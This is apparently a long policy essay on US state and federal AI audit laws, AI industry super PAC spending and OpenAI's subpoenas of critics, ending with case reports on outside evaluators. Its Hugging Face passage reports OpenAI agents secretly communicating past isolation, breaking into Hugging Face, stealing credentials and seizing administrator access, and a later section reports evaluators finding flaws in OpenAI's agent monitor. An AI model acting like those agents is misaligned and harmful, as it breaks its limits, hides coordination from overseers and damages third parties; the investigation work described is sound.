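In October 2024, more than 60 companies, universities and nonprofits, including OpenAI and Anthropic, sent Congress a letter asking it to establish the US AI Safety Institute by law before the end of the year. The institute had no statute, so the next president could have closed it. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, organised the letter with Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Congress ended its session without passing such a law. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI, dropping "safety" from its name. It apparently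 still had no statute in June 2026, because a draft federal bill from that month would have established it, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a Californian staff analysis.

Both sides supported the institute, but this required little of developers because it tested models with their consent and could not delay a release. Advocates hoped for a public body that would learn to test models well. Developers hoped for a federal body to deal with, perhaps instead of many state ones. OpenAI made the developers' hope explicit in March 2025, when it proposed to the White House that companies working voluntarily with the federal government should get relief from state laws on frontier models. Advocates who wanted both the institute and state laws could hardly accept the institute as a replacement for those laws.

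Public computing has also had wide support but little legislation. Members of Congress introduced the CREATE AI Act in 2023 to make the National AI Research Resource permanent. It did not pass, and its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025 while the National Science Foundation kept the resource's pilot running.

California has gone a little further in legislation. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have created a public computing cluster called CalCompute. That bill did not become law, but the California Legislature (2025) included a consortium to create CalCompute for AI research and safety testing in SB 53. SB 53 made this work depend on money in a later state budget, so its passage did not fund the cluster. Public computing suits both sides because it does not threaten any company's releases, but that also means it does little to check them.

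### Audit clauses in four state bills

In February 2024, California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill first relied on developers to certify their own compliance to a new state agency. The version that legislators passed in August would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted report. OpenAI opposed the bill that month and said Congress should make such rules. Google and Meta also opposed it. Anthropic had asked in July for narrower penalties and no new agency. After Wiener made many of the changes Anthropic wanted, the company told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk said California should probably pass the bill.

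Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that he did so because the bill set strict standards based on a model's size without considering whether anyone used the model in a high-risk setting. That objection concerns the bill's scope and does not show that he opposed auditors.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, had no audit clause when he introduced it in January 2025. A later version would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor each year to assess whether they were following their own safety protocols. The auditor would have had access to any material it reasonably needed, and the results would have gone to the state's Attorney General. Legislators removed the clause in early September 2025. Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September, and Newsom signed it later that month.

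The Assembly committee did not name anyone who had asked for the removal. Anthropic's endorsement came after the removal, but that is weak evidence that the company wanted the clause gone. Anthropic had written in March 2024 that it expected some kind of outside testing to become a legal requirement, and that nobody yet knew what the requirement should be. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote to Newsom asking California to accept companies' federal or European commitments as compliance with the state's rules.

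The committee lists three other Californian bills from 2025 that, like SB 53, had an audit clause in an earlier version: one on companion chatbots, one on chatbots for children and one on bias in health care. By July 2026, California had not enacted any requirement for an independent AI audit.

The committee found a possible explanation in a letter from four trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, which represents technology companies. The associations wanted auditors to be certified professionals who follow common standards, have a duty of confidentiality and face legal penalties for misconduct. They called the supply of AI auditing "virtually non-existent". The committee concluded that the main obstacle was a lack of rules for auditors rather than a lack of interest in audits. This conclusion seems generous to the associations, since they wrote the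 letter to oppose AB 1405, a bill to regulate auditors.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill would have required developers spending at least $100 million on training to publish a safety protocol and take appropriate precautions against disasters that killed more than 100 people or did over $1 billion in damage. The state could have sued violators for between $10 million and $30 million. Salib (2025) defended the bill in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* against several writers who feared AI disasters but opposed it.

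Kevin Frazier, one of the critics, argued that there might not be enough independent auditors to check compliance. Salib replied that most of the critics' objections, such as vague terms and overstretched regulators, would apply to any law. That reply is less convincing about auditors, because most laws do not depend on a profession with a few hundred members. But a shortage of auditors is a reason to give developers more time before their first audit, not a strong reason to reject a bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments. The amended law resembles SB 53 and does not require an outside audit. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for it at the time, while asking for federal legislation. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

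Illinois kept the audit clause in SB 315, which its legislature passed in May 2026. The bill largely copies SB 53, but it also requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to retain an outside auditor every year. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describe any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls and disclose the auditor's own conflicts of interest. The Attorney General and the state's emergency agency can see the full report, and the developer must publish a summary. The governor had signalled by July that he would sign the bill, and in September Charnock and colleagues cited it as an existing regulatory requirement.

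OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported SB 315. A company that backed evaluators only to keep evaluation voluntary would have opposed it. The bill also exempts small companies, so it would be a poor way to burden them. However, both companies already work with outside evaluators, and SB 315 requires little that would be hard for them. The developer chooses the auditor, who cannot stop a release and mainly checks whether the developer follows its own safety framework, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass.

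Anthropic has since asked for more than Illinois requires. In June 2026 Amodei compared AI models to aircraft and proposed mandatory testing by a qualified third party for models above a certain size. The government would block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Anthropic's accompanying framework would let evaluators see unredacted risk reports and publish their disagreements with them, including any concerns about the company's conduct during the review. A developer would normally resist a test that can stop a release, so Anthropic may expect its own models to pass or its rivals' models to fail. Under its proposal, developers would still choose their evaluators.

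### How the IVO model works

Under Fathom's model, legislators don't have to write technical tests into law, because licensed private verifiers, or IVOs, assess developers who ask for verification. Passing has some legal effect. Senator Jerry McNerney was the author of California's SB 813, and Fathom was its sponsor, which in California means that it promoted and formally backed the bill. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which collects the bill's versions, shows that it began as a measure on how long occupational therapists should keep records. McNerney replaced the text in March 2025, and amendments over the next 18 months changed nearly every part of the model.

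The 2025 version of the bill would have had the Attorney General designate private verifiers for three years at a time. The final law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives that role to the state's Government Operations Agency. An applicant must show that it employs technical experts, manages its conflicts of interest and can reach conclusions free from the control of the company it assesses. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for instance after a misleading audit report or a lapse in cybersecurity.

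Legislators changed their minds about who should set the criteria. Under the 2025 version of the bill, each verifier would have submitted its own plan for keeping risks acceptable, including risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI models that act autonomously. By June 2026 the bill gave this work to a seven-member state commission, which would have written a minimum standard for compliance with state law and a higher standard for companies that wanted to show they did better. Under the final law, which has no commission, each IVO proposes its own benchmarks and methods when it applies. This makes it easy to keep the tests current, but two IVOs could use different tests and reach different conclusions about the same model.

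A developer picks an IVO and may pay it reasonable market rates for the verification. The one safeguard is that no payment may depend on the result. The law does not provide for random assignment, a central fund or repeat measurements, which made up most of the successful reform in Gujarat. Each year an IVO must report to the agency and the legislature on its methods and relevant changes to its governance and funding, but it does not have to report what it found at any company.

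Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, told CNBC (2026) that without government oversight, evaluators who depended on AI companies for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff". California's main protection against this is the agency's power to end a designation. That power will work only if the agency learns that an audit was too lenient, but the law does not require anyone to check an IVO's work by repeating it.

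### The safe harbour in SB 813

The legal effect of a good result changed the most. If a hospital patient had sued an AI developer because its model recommended a dangerous dose, the March 2025 version would have given the developer a defence to liability if an approved body had certified the model at the time of the injury. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield", and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) used a harsher term, "civil immunity".

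In May 2025 McNerney weakened the bill's legal defence for developers. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, which the person suing would have had to disprove. The January 2026 version contained neither the defence nor the presumption. Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit, so a jury can weigh it with the other evidence. Failing to meet a standard under the law also does not automatically make a company liable.

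A hypothetical example shows how this changed a developer's incentive to hire an IVO. Suppose the developer expects ten lawsuits, each with a 30% chance of costing it $20 million, for an expected loss of $60 million. A complete defence would save it all $60 million. If a presumption of reasonable care halved its chance of losing each case, it would save $30 million. If evidence of an audit reduced the chance from 30% to 27%, it would save $6 million, barely more than an audit costing $5 million. A complete defence would have attracted the most customers to IVOs, but it would also have given them the most reason to look for a lenient one. The final law weakens that incentive, but it may also leave IVOs with few customers.

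The bill's supporters and opponents changed as the bill did. In January 2026 the Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) listed only Fathom and 21 individuals in support. The opponents included TechNet and the Chamber of Commerce, but also the Consumer Attorneys of California, the Children's Advocacy Institute and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. By July those last three were no longer listed as opponents, and the remaining opponents represented business. The supporters now included parents' groups, Oakland Privacy and the Alliance for Secure AI. Other parts of the bill had also changed, but lawyers for injured people had an obvious reason to object to a liability shield.

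Fathom argued in January that IVOs could adapt to new technology and risks faster than fixed rules could. It compared them with the private board that sets American accounting standards and with LEED, a voluntary rating for green buildings. The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* made a free-market case for the earlier, certifying version. It supported the bill's reliance on voluntary cooperation but warned lawmakers against deciding too early what the rules should be and who should judge compliance. In July the Alliance for Secure AI praised the proposed commission for keeping technical requirements out of the statute. Legislators then kept the verifiers but removed the commission, the public body that was to set their standards.

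TechNet complained in January that the bill "lacks clear incentives", possibly because it no longer included the shield. By July its main concern was that states would adopt different rules, since Ohio was considering its own IVO bill and Connecticut was considering a pilot programme. The Chamber of Commerce doubted that seven commissioners could know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other industry that uses AI. This criticism was reasonable, and the final law relies on working groups that must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The Business Software Alliance, another trade association, remained opposed to the bill in September because national and international standards were still developing.

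On 30 August the Assembly passed SB 813 by 67 votes to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), and no senator voted against the amended version. Anthropic backed SB 813 and AB 1405 in August. OpenAI formally endorsed both on 9 September, the day Newsom signed them, which was too late to affect a vote, though it may have supported them privately earlier.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a safe harbour for researchers and auditors, whereas SB 813's early versions would have protected developers. Brundage and colleagues would cover those who act in good faith, provided the auditors follow established best practices, and they want to avoid a gap in liability. Contributors to the paper included Bri Treece of Fathom and Lauren Wagner of the Abundance Institute, which opposed SB 813 in the same month. Contributors did not have to endorse every claim in the paper, but their involvement suggests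 that the idea of auditing has broader support than any particular bill.

### AB 1405's register of auditors

AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, regulates auditors whether or not they want to be IVOs. The state must set up a register by January 2029, and from then on only auditors on it may conduct covered AI audits in California. Both laws define a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. An evaluator who only measured how well a model could hack computers would therefore probably not have to register.

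The rules on independence are stricter than those in SB 813. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) says that auditors may not take on a covered audit if a financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They also may not evaluate their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the same company within the past 12 months. They must keep their reports for at least ten years, which would help investigators learn what the auditor knew before an accident.

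CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reported that when Newsom signed the two bills, Bauer-Kahan said industry could not be left to "simply grade its own homework". But neither law requires a developer in California to have an audit, so developers can still rely on their own assessments. Senator McNerney's office describes SB 813 as a voluntary framework. Companies had objected to compulsory audits because there were no recognised auditors. The two laws remove that excuse, since there should be a list of recognised auditors by 2029.

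The state may move sooner, because on 18 September Newsom signed an executive order that brought forward some of the two laws' deadlines by about a year. In it, he also asked a group of experts to recommend stronger AI safety laws. The order's possible measures include placing IVOs inside frontier companies and a "kill switch" that the government could verify.

### The FRONTIER Act and federal pre-emption

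In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act, which was more demanding than California's laws. CAISI would have licensed IVOs, and every large frontier developer would have had to retain one to verify its compliance twice a year. The IVO would have seen unredacted documents and judged both whether the developer's safety framework was adequate and whether the developer followed it. It could therefore have failed a company for having a weak framework, which the Illinois audit does not clearly allow. CAISI would have published combined findings and could have referred violations to the Attorney General.

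The same two members introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, with IVOs as a key provision. Freedman says Fathom helped draft language for it and gave technical advice. In September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said he had met one of the sponsors to express support for the IVO clause, which does not establish that he supported the whole bill. In October CNBC still described the Act as a bill that only some lawmakers favoured.

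Fathom helped write both this bill and SB 813, so it is open to the criticism Leicht made of Hendrycks, that advocates help create work for organisations close to them. Fathom is also one of AVERI's donors. But experts from interest groups often help draft American legislation, and Fathom's role is public. Legislators also rejected much of what it wanted in California, including the safe harbour.

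Developers and advocates disagree more about federal pre-emption than about the IVO clause. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on most state AI laws as part of a budget bill. Frazier and two other scholars, Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein, favoured a ban because they preferred one national set of rules. Ball and Rozenshtein added that one state's views on the risks of AI might not represent the country's. OpenAI had already asked for relief from state laws. In June Amodei publicly opposed the ten-year ban as too blunt. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order, unlike an act of Congress, cannot override a state law.

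Salib argued that pre-emption would solve a problem that did not exist, because in June 2025 no state had a law aimed at catastrophic AI risks. He said states could copy the first good law, and Congress could step in later if their laws conflicted. He also expected no federal safety law soon, so a ban on state laws would leave the country with no rules. Events have mostly supported him. New York and Illinois followed California closely, and more than a year later Congress had bills but no law. But the states have begun to differ on audits. Illinois requires them, while California only regulates the people who carry them out, so TechNet's complaint about a patchwork is stronger in 2026 than it would have been when Salib wrote.

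A federal law that required audits and replaced weaker state laws could satisfy both sides. Advocates would lose if Congress removed the state laws before requiring audits, or if CAISI lacked the staff to supervise the IVOs. OpenAI's public statements are consistent with either outcome. On 9 September it asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements, and Lehane wrote that California could help establish the rules until Congress acted.

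### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump presented a one-page accord to technology executives at the White House. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The accord makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and encourages it to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

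The accord does not require evaluators to publish anything or companies to act on bad findings, so it was easy to sign. Support for the FRONTIER Act from the same six signatories would have meant much more. Still, the accord may make it awkward for Google, Meta or xAI to refuse outside evaluators altogether, and journalists can ask each company which evaluator it has hired. It is harder to judge whether the accord helps or hinders legislation. Trump praised the executives for their "tremendous self-policing", which sounds like a reason not to pass a law, though OpenAI and Anthropic had both asked for binding federal rules earlier in the year.

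### Where the parties stood

All of these measures, and Anthropic's own proposal, leave the choice of evaluator to the developer. The federal draft would restrict that choice the most, by limiting it to licensed IVOs. Advocates have pressed legislators harder on whether audits should happen than on who should pick the auditor, even though evidence from other industries suggests that who picks the auditor matters a great deal.

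| Measure | Audit required? | Who chooses the auditor? | What the public sees | After a bad finding | Safe harbour or pre-emption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Yes, yearly | Developer | Redacted report | Attorney General could sue over violations | No safe harbour |
| SB 53, earlier version (2025) | Yes, yearly | Developer | Unclear | Results go to Attorney General | Unclear |
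| SB 53, signed (2025) | No | Developer, if it wants one | No audit report required | No audit consequence | No safe harbour for audits |
| RAISE Act, signed (2025) | No | Developer, if it wants one | No audit report required | No audit consequence | No safe harbour for audits |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Yes, yearly | Developer | Summary | State officials can read the full report | Unclear |
| SB 813, March 2025 version | No | Developer | Verifier's general yearly report | Loss of certificate | Defence to liability |
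| SB 813, signed (2026) | No | Developer | No company findings required | None specified | Audit counts as evidence |
| AB 1405, signed (2026) | No | Developer | Register of auditors | Report includes remedies | Unclear |
| Federal draft (June 2026) | Yes, twice a year | Developer, among licensed IVOs | Combined findings | Possible referral to Attorney General | Unclear |
| White House accord (2026) | No | Developer | Nothing required | None | None |

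A company's public position on a bill does not show why the company took it or what it asked for in private. A trade association can also oppose a bill without disclosing which of its members wanted it to. For example, Google and Meta are not named among the opponents of SB 813, but that is not evidence that they supported it. Campaign spending is recorded separately and does not always match the positions stated in letters. The dates below matter because several endorsements came after legislators had removed the audit clause or finished voting.

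| Measure | Safety advocates | Anthropic | OpenAI | Other developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Institute letter | Signed, October 2024 | Signed, October 2024 | Signed, October 2024 | Several signed |
| SB 1047 | Supported, 2024 | Qualified support, August 2024 | Opposed, August 2024 | Google and Meta opposed; Musk supported, August 2024 |
| SB 53 | Supported, 2025 | Supported, September 2025, after the audit clause had gone | Asked for other ways to comply, August 2025 | Unclear |
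| RAISE Act | Supported, 2025 | Supported at signing, December 2025 | Supported at signing, December 2025 | Unclear |
| Illinois SB 315 | Unclear | Supported by June 2026 | Supported by June 2026 | Unclear |
| SB 813 | Supported, some with requests for changes, July 2026 | Supported, August 2026 | Supported, 9 September 2026 | Unclear; trade associations opposed |
| AB 1405 | Alliance for Secure AI supported, July 2026 | Supported, August 2026 | Supported, 9 September 2026 | Unclear; trade associations opposed |
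| FRONTIER Act | Fathom helped draft it, 2026 | Unclear | Supported the IVO clause, September 2026 | Unclear |
| White House accord | Not parties to it | Signed, September 2026 | Signed, September 2026 | Google, Meta and xAI signed, September 2026 |

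## Campaign spending and legal pressure on advocacy groups

In the 2026 congressional elections, people who run or invest in AI companies funded two rival networks of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. OpenAI's president helped finance Leading the Future, which wants Congress to override state AI laws. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the other network, which wants stronger safeguards. Both companies had backed the same audit bills in Illinois and California, so their support for auditors did not predict which side of the dispute over state law they or their executives would fund.

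### Leading the Future

Leading the Future started in August 2025. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) says the group's mission is to oppose policies that "stifle innovation", help China overtake America in AI, or delay AI's benefits. It passes money to Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans. A later committee, Building the Future, supports candidates who favour data centres. By late November 2026, the network had raised $80.8 million and spent $37.3 million on 50 races, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a summary of federal election filings.

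More than nine-tenths of that money came from two sources. Andreessen Horowitz gave $50 million, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists only one contribution to its main committee in the first three months of 2026, $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz. The filing attributes half to Marc Andreessen and half to his co-founder, Ben Horowitz.

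The Brockmans had promised $50 million, but Greg Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to give the second half and called the matter "so much of a distraction", according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك* (Emarat Al Youm, 2026), which summarised leaked internal messages, reported that employees had warned that his support for the network was hurting OpenAI's reputation and could drive talented people to Anthropic. The Brockmans gave as individuals, and OpenAI's own positions on state bills had become friendlier by then, but its employees evidently doubted that outsiders would distinguish the Brockmans' donations from the company's positions.

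### Public First Action and its allies

Public First Action funds a super PAC called Public First, a committee for Democrats called Jobs and Democracy, and one for Republicans called Defending Our Values. When Anthropic (2026) announced its first $20 million for the group in February, it said it supported a federal framework but opposed pre-emption of state laws unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards. It also wanted more transparency from developers and tighter export controls on AI chips. It gave another $20 million in July.

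In April, *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, published by the AI politics publication Transformer, reported that Anthropic had barred the nonprofit Public First from spending its donation on election advertisements. Many journalists had assumed that the company was paying for such advertisements. Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked about the law that prohibits government contractors from making political contributions. Transformer thought Anthropic's earlier vagueness had probably helped Public First look like a match for Leading the Future.

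Anthropic's gift can still increase election spending indirectly. Tax rules stop a nonprofit of this kind from making election work its main activity, which usually means keeping that work below half of total spending. If Public First Action spent Anthropic's $40 million on public education and had another $40 million from other donors, it could spend nearly all of the other donors' money on elections. Without Anthropic's gift, it would have to keep election spending below $20 million.

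In June, two Democratic operatives formed Guardrails Alliance, another committee on the safety side, to oppose Leading the Future, and its backers include union members and AI safety researchers, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

### The contests of 2026

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The two networks rarely opposed each other directly. The table combines figures from Citation Needed and from Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) and *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) with press reports of the results.

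| Race | Leading the Future network | Safety side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | Public First network: $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| Florida 25th District | Over $300,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat), in the primary | Public First network: $857,000 for Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz beat Singer |
| South Carolina, Senate | $5.2 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | None reported | Graham lost |
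| Montana, House | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | Guardrails Alliance opposed Flint | Flint lost |
| Colorado 8th District | None reported | Public First network: $599,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
| North Carolina 4th District, Democratic primary | None reported | Public First network: $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee | Foushee won |

The New York primary in June drew more money than all the others in the table combined. Leading the Future spent 22% of its election budget against Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, and nothing against any Republican. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traces this approach to the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC built up a very large fund, punished candidates who favoured regulation and rewarded friendly ones in both parties. Defeating a well-known author of a state law might make legislators elsewhere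 more cautious, which would matter far more to the donors than one seat. But the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so legislators could conclude that the position itself was politically safe.

In Florida's race for governor, both sides supported the Republican Byron Donalds. Leading the Future funded a committee backing him, and Public First ran advertisements for him that cited his apparent opposition to federal pre-emption. At least one of the groups may have misjudged him, or both may have wanted the goodwill of a likely winner.

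After the New York primary, both networks became cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. He quotes a campaign finance researcher who thought the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centres. Leading the Future put most of its general election money into safe seats, which can produce an impressive list of winners without changing any result. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that most of the two industries' money in competitive races had backed losers.

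Advocates of regulation claimed the November results as a victory. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quotes Brad Carson, who leads Public First with the former Republican congressman Chris Stewart, as saying Graham's defeat showed that supporting data centres "can't help you". Graham lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points, and voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures that night. But Democrats did well across the country, and several Republicans whom Public First backed also lost. Voters who object to data centres may also have no opinion about audits of frontier models. The results are stronger evidence that the AI industry is unpopular than that its critics' spending worked.

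### Why a developer would pay for rules

Anthropic's critics say it is buying an advantage. Citation Needed's *Public First* repeats their suggestion that the policies Anthropic pushes would benefit its business. Rules that Anthropic already meets could raise its rivals' costs. Chip export controls would slow its Chinese competitors. A reputation for caution also attracts staff, as the messages from worried OpenAI employees suggest.

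Anthropic says it gave the money out of conviction. It wrote in February that good rules would bring more scrutiny of companies like itself, and that transparency requirements should apply only to developers of the most powerful models.

If Anthropic mainly wants an advantage, it should support rules that it already meets, press hardest for those that hurt its competitors, and lose interest when a rule might delay its own models. If it mainly acts on conviction, it should ask for stricter rules as models become more dangerous, including rules that would stop it from releasing a model. Its position in February fits either motive, because transparency would have been only a small burden on it. By July Anthropic (2026) was saying that transparency was no longer enough. It repeated Amodei's June call for mandatory outside testing and a government power to block releases, and added a request for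 civil penalties. That fits conviction better, though asking for a law is much easier than obeying one. Its wish to exempt smaller developers counts against the idea that it wants to burden start-ups, but it could still want to bind OpenAI.

Gifts from individual employees are more informative about motive. Transformer's *Public First* (2026) lists $1 million from Dario Amodei and $999,900 from Peter Lofgren, a member of Anthropic's technical staff. If an employee with $20 million in Anthropic shares (an invented figure) gave $1 million, the gift would have to raise the company's value by 5% for the employee to break even. That is a lot to expect from a small part of one network's budget. An employee who wanted only money would keep the $1 million and let colleagues give instead. These gifts are therefore fairly good evidence that some people at Anthropic believe in the cause, although they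 do not show why the company gave its $40 million.

Employees of rival developers gave to the same committee. Among them, Kate Woolverton of Google DeepMind gave $250,000 and Dillon Bowen of OpenAI gave $5,000. OpenAI's president funded the opposing network. The Brockmans may be just as sincere in opposing a patchwork of state rules.

### What the filings leave out

Super PACs must name their donors, but a nonprofit that gives to a super PAC usually does not have to name its own. According to Transformer, Public First Action had given its three super PACs about $24 million by the end of September, out of roughly $30 million they received from outside the network. Since Anthropic's money cannot go to elections, the $24 million must have come from other donors, most of whom the public cannot identify. Transformer, which classes the network as "pro-safety", had already complained about this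 in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, when undisclosed donors had given at least $5.5 million.

Leading the Future's nonprofit, Build American AI, does not disclose its donors and has not yet disclosed how much it has raised. The network told NOTUS (2026) that it and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and began 2026 with $70 million in cash, but its main committee's filing shows $39.3 million at the start of the year. The affiliates may have held the rest, and the larger total may have included pledges such as the $25 million that Brockman later decided not to give.

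Filings also leave out much of the advertising. In July, Public First Action announced $15 million to support a dozen Republicans in Congress, but by December its Republican super PAC had reported only $7.9 million in election spending. One of the nonprofit's advertisements said that New Jersey needed leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer and asked viewers to call him. The advertisement did not tell anyone how to vote, so it may not count as political activity under tax rules.

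Payments to contractors can be just as hard to trace. Tech Oversight (2026), a group critical of large technology companies, accuses Leading the Future of hiding its consultants by paying them through a firm, Prusik Partners. The filing lists a $27,818.75 payment to Prusik for strategy, management consulting and legal fees, which is consistent with both the accusation and ordinary subcontracting. Bloomberg (2026) reported a complaint about the transparency of such spending, and the super PACs denied wrongdoing.

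Even the disclosed campaign money is large compared with evaluators' income. The two networks spent about $23 million on Bores, well above what METR received in contributions in all of 2024, and Anthropic gave Public First Action nearly three times METR's total for that year. METR's newer funding commitments are not far below the $79 million that all AI super PACs spent on congressional races. But METR can spread its money over several years of work, while most of the campaign money paid for advertisements that had no use after election day.

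### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI tried to find out who was funding some of its critics. Elon Musk had sued to stop the company from moving from nonprofit control to a more conventional business structure, and OpenAI suspected that he was behind some of the groups that opposed the change. Its lawyers used the case to subpoena documents from several nonprofits.

OpenAI asked Encode, an advocacy group that had filed a brief on Musk's side and sponsored California's SB 53, about its funders and any contact with Musk. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said a sheriff's deputy also came to his home with a demand for his private messages about SB 53, while legislators were still debating the bill. Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, a small watchdog that tracks AI companies' promises, said OpenAI wanted his group's funding information and its communications with journalists,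 congressional offices and former OpenAI employees about the restructuring.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had taken Musk's side in court without fully disclosing its funding. He said this gave OpenAI good reason to ask whether a competitor was involved, and he called subpoenas a normal part of a lawsuit. Both groups denied that Musk funded them. Encode refused to hand over the private messages, and Calvin said in October 2025 that OpenAI had never responded to its objection. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised OpenAI's conduct.

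It was fair for OpenAI to ask about funding, because Musk runs a rival company and groups that share a hidden donor can appear independent. Safety advocates ask the same question about Build American AI, and anyone worried about hidden influence should also ask it about Public First Action.

The same question can frighten people away from a small group. Donors may stop giving if they expect a powerful company to learn their names, and former employees may stop talking to a group whose messages could end up with their old employer. The US Supreme Court recognised this danger as early as 1958, when it refused to let Alabama force the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, to hand over its membership list, because members could face retaliation. Answering a subpoena also takes lawyers and weeks of work, which OpenAI can manage much more easily than an organisation with a handful of staff.

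The breadth of the demands makes OpenAI's explanation less convincing. It could have asked both groups only whether Musk or his companies had given them money or instructions. Messages about SB 53 had little to do with whether OpenAI could restructure, but would have been useful to a company that wanted to know how its critics were lobbying. That does not prove that OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone, since lawyers often ask for more than they need. But a subpoena can have much the same effect on a small group whatever the intent. Johnston said The Midas Project later had trouble getting insurance because of the subpoena.

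## Case reports: outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave a few outside evaluators access to internal data, systems and staff. The terms of that access are better evidence of what a developer will accept than its endorsement of a bill, because the company has to comply with them immediately. Some of the terms are public because evaluators negotiated the right to describe them.

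### The Hugging Face investigation

On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and code. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but roughly 1,200 of them found an unsanctioned way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's restructuring. About 700 joined the attack. They ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole credentials and copied private code. Agents also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's systems.

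OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate. They had two days on site at first, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, the magazine Mother Jones reported. METR took no payment for the work. If all three had spent eight hours of each day reading the agents' messages and files, they would have had about seven seconds per message or file. So they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they admitted had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

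The investigators could not query the model involved or directly access data from OpenAI's infrastructure, according to Charnock and colleagues. So before the investigators arrived, OpenAI had already decided much of what they could learn. Even so, an outside account of the incident, including a description of its limits, was available by 26 August, five weeks after OpenAI's disclosure.

It is unclear how much OpenAI could remove from that account. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the resulting post, a condition METR (2026) disclosed at the top. A right to approve a report is more dangerous to an evaluator than a right to redact it, because the company can block the whole report.

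On 22 October METR published another report on OpenAI. One employee each from METR and Redwood had spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, and they found several new vulnerabilities. The findings describe the system as of 21 July or earlier, at least three months before publication. OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this, according to a note in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Delaying publication so that a company can repair weaknesses is sensible, but unless evaluators return to check, readers have only the company's word that it did so.

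### Two pledges and five conditions

On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down. He wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, which he considered key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices. The same day, Altman promised that OpenAI would give outsiders the same access as employees.

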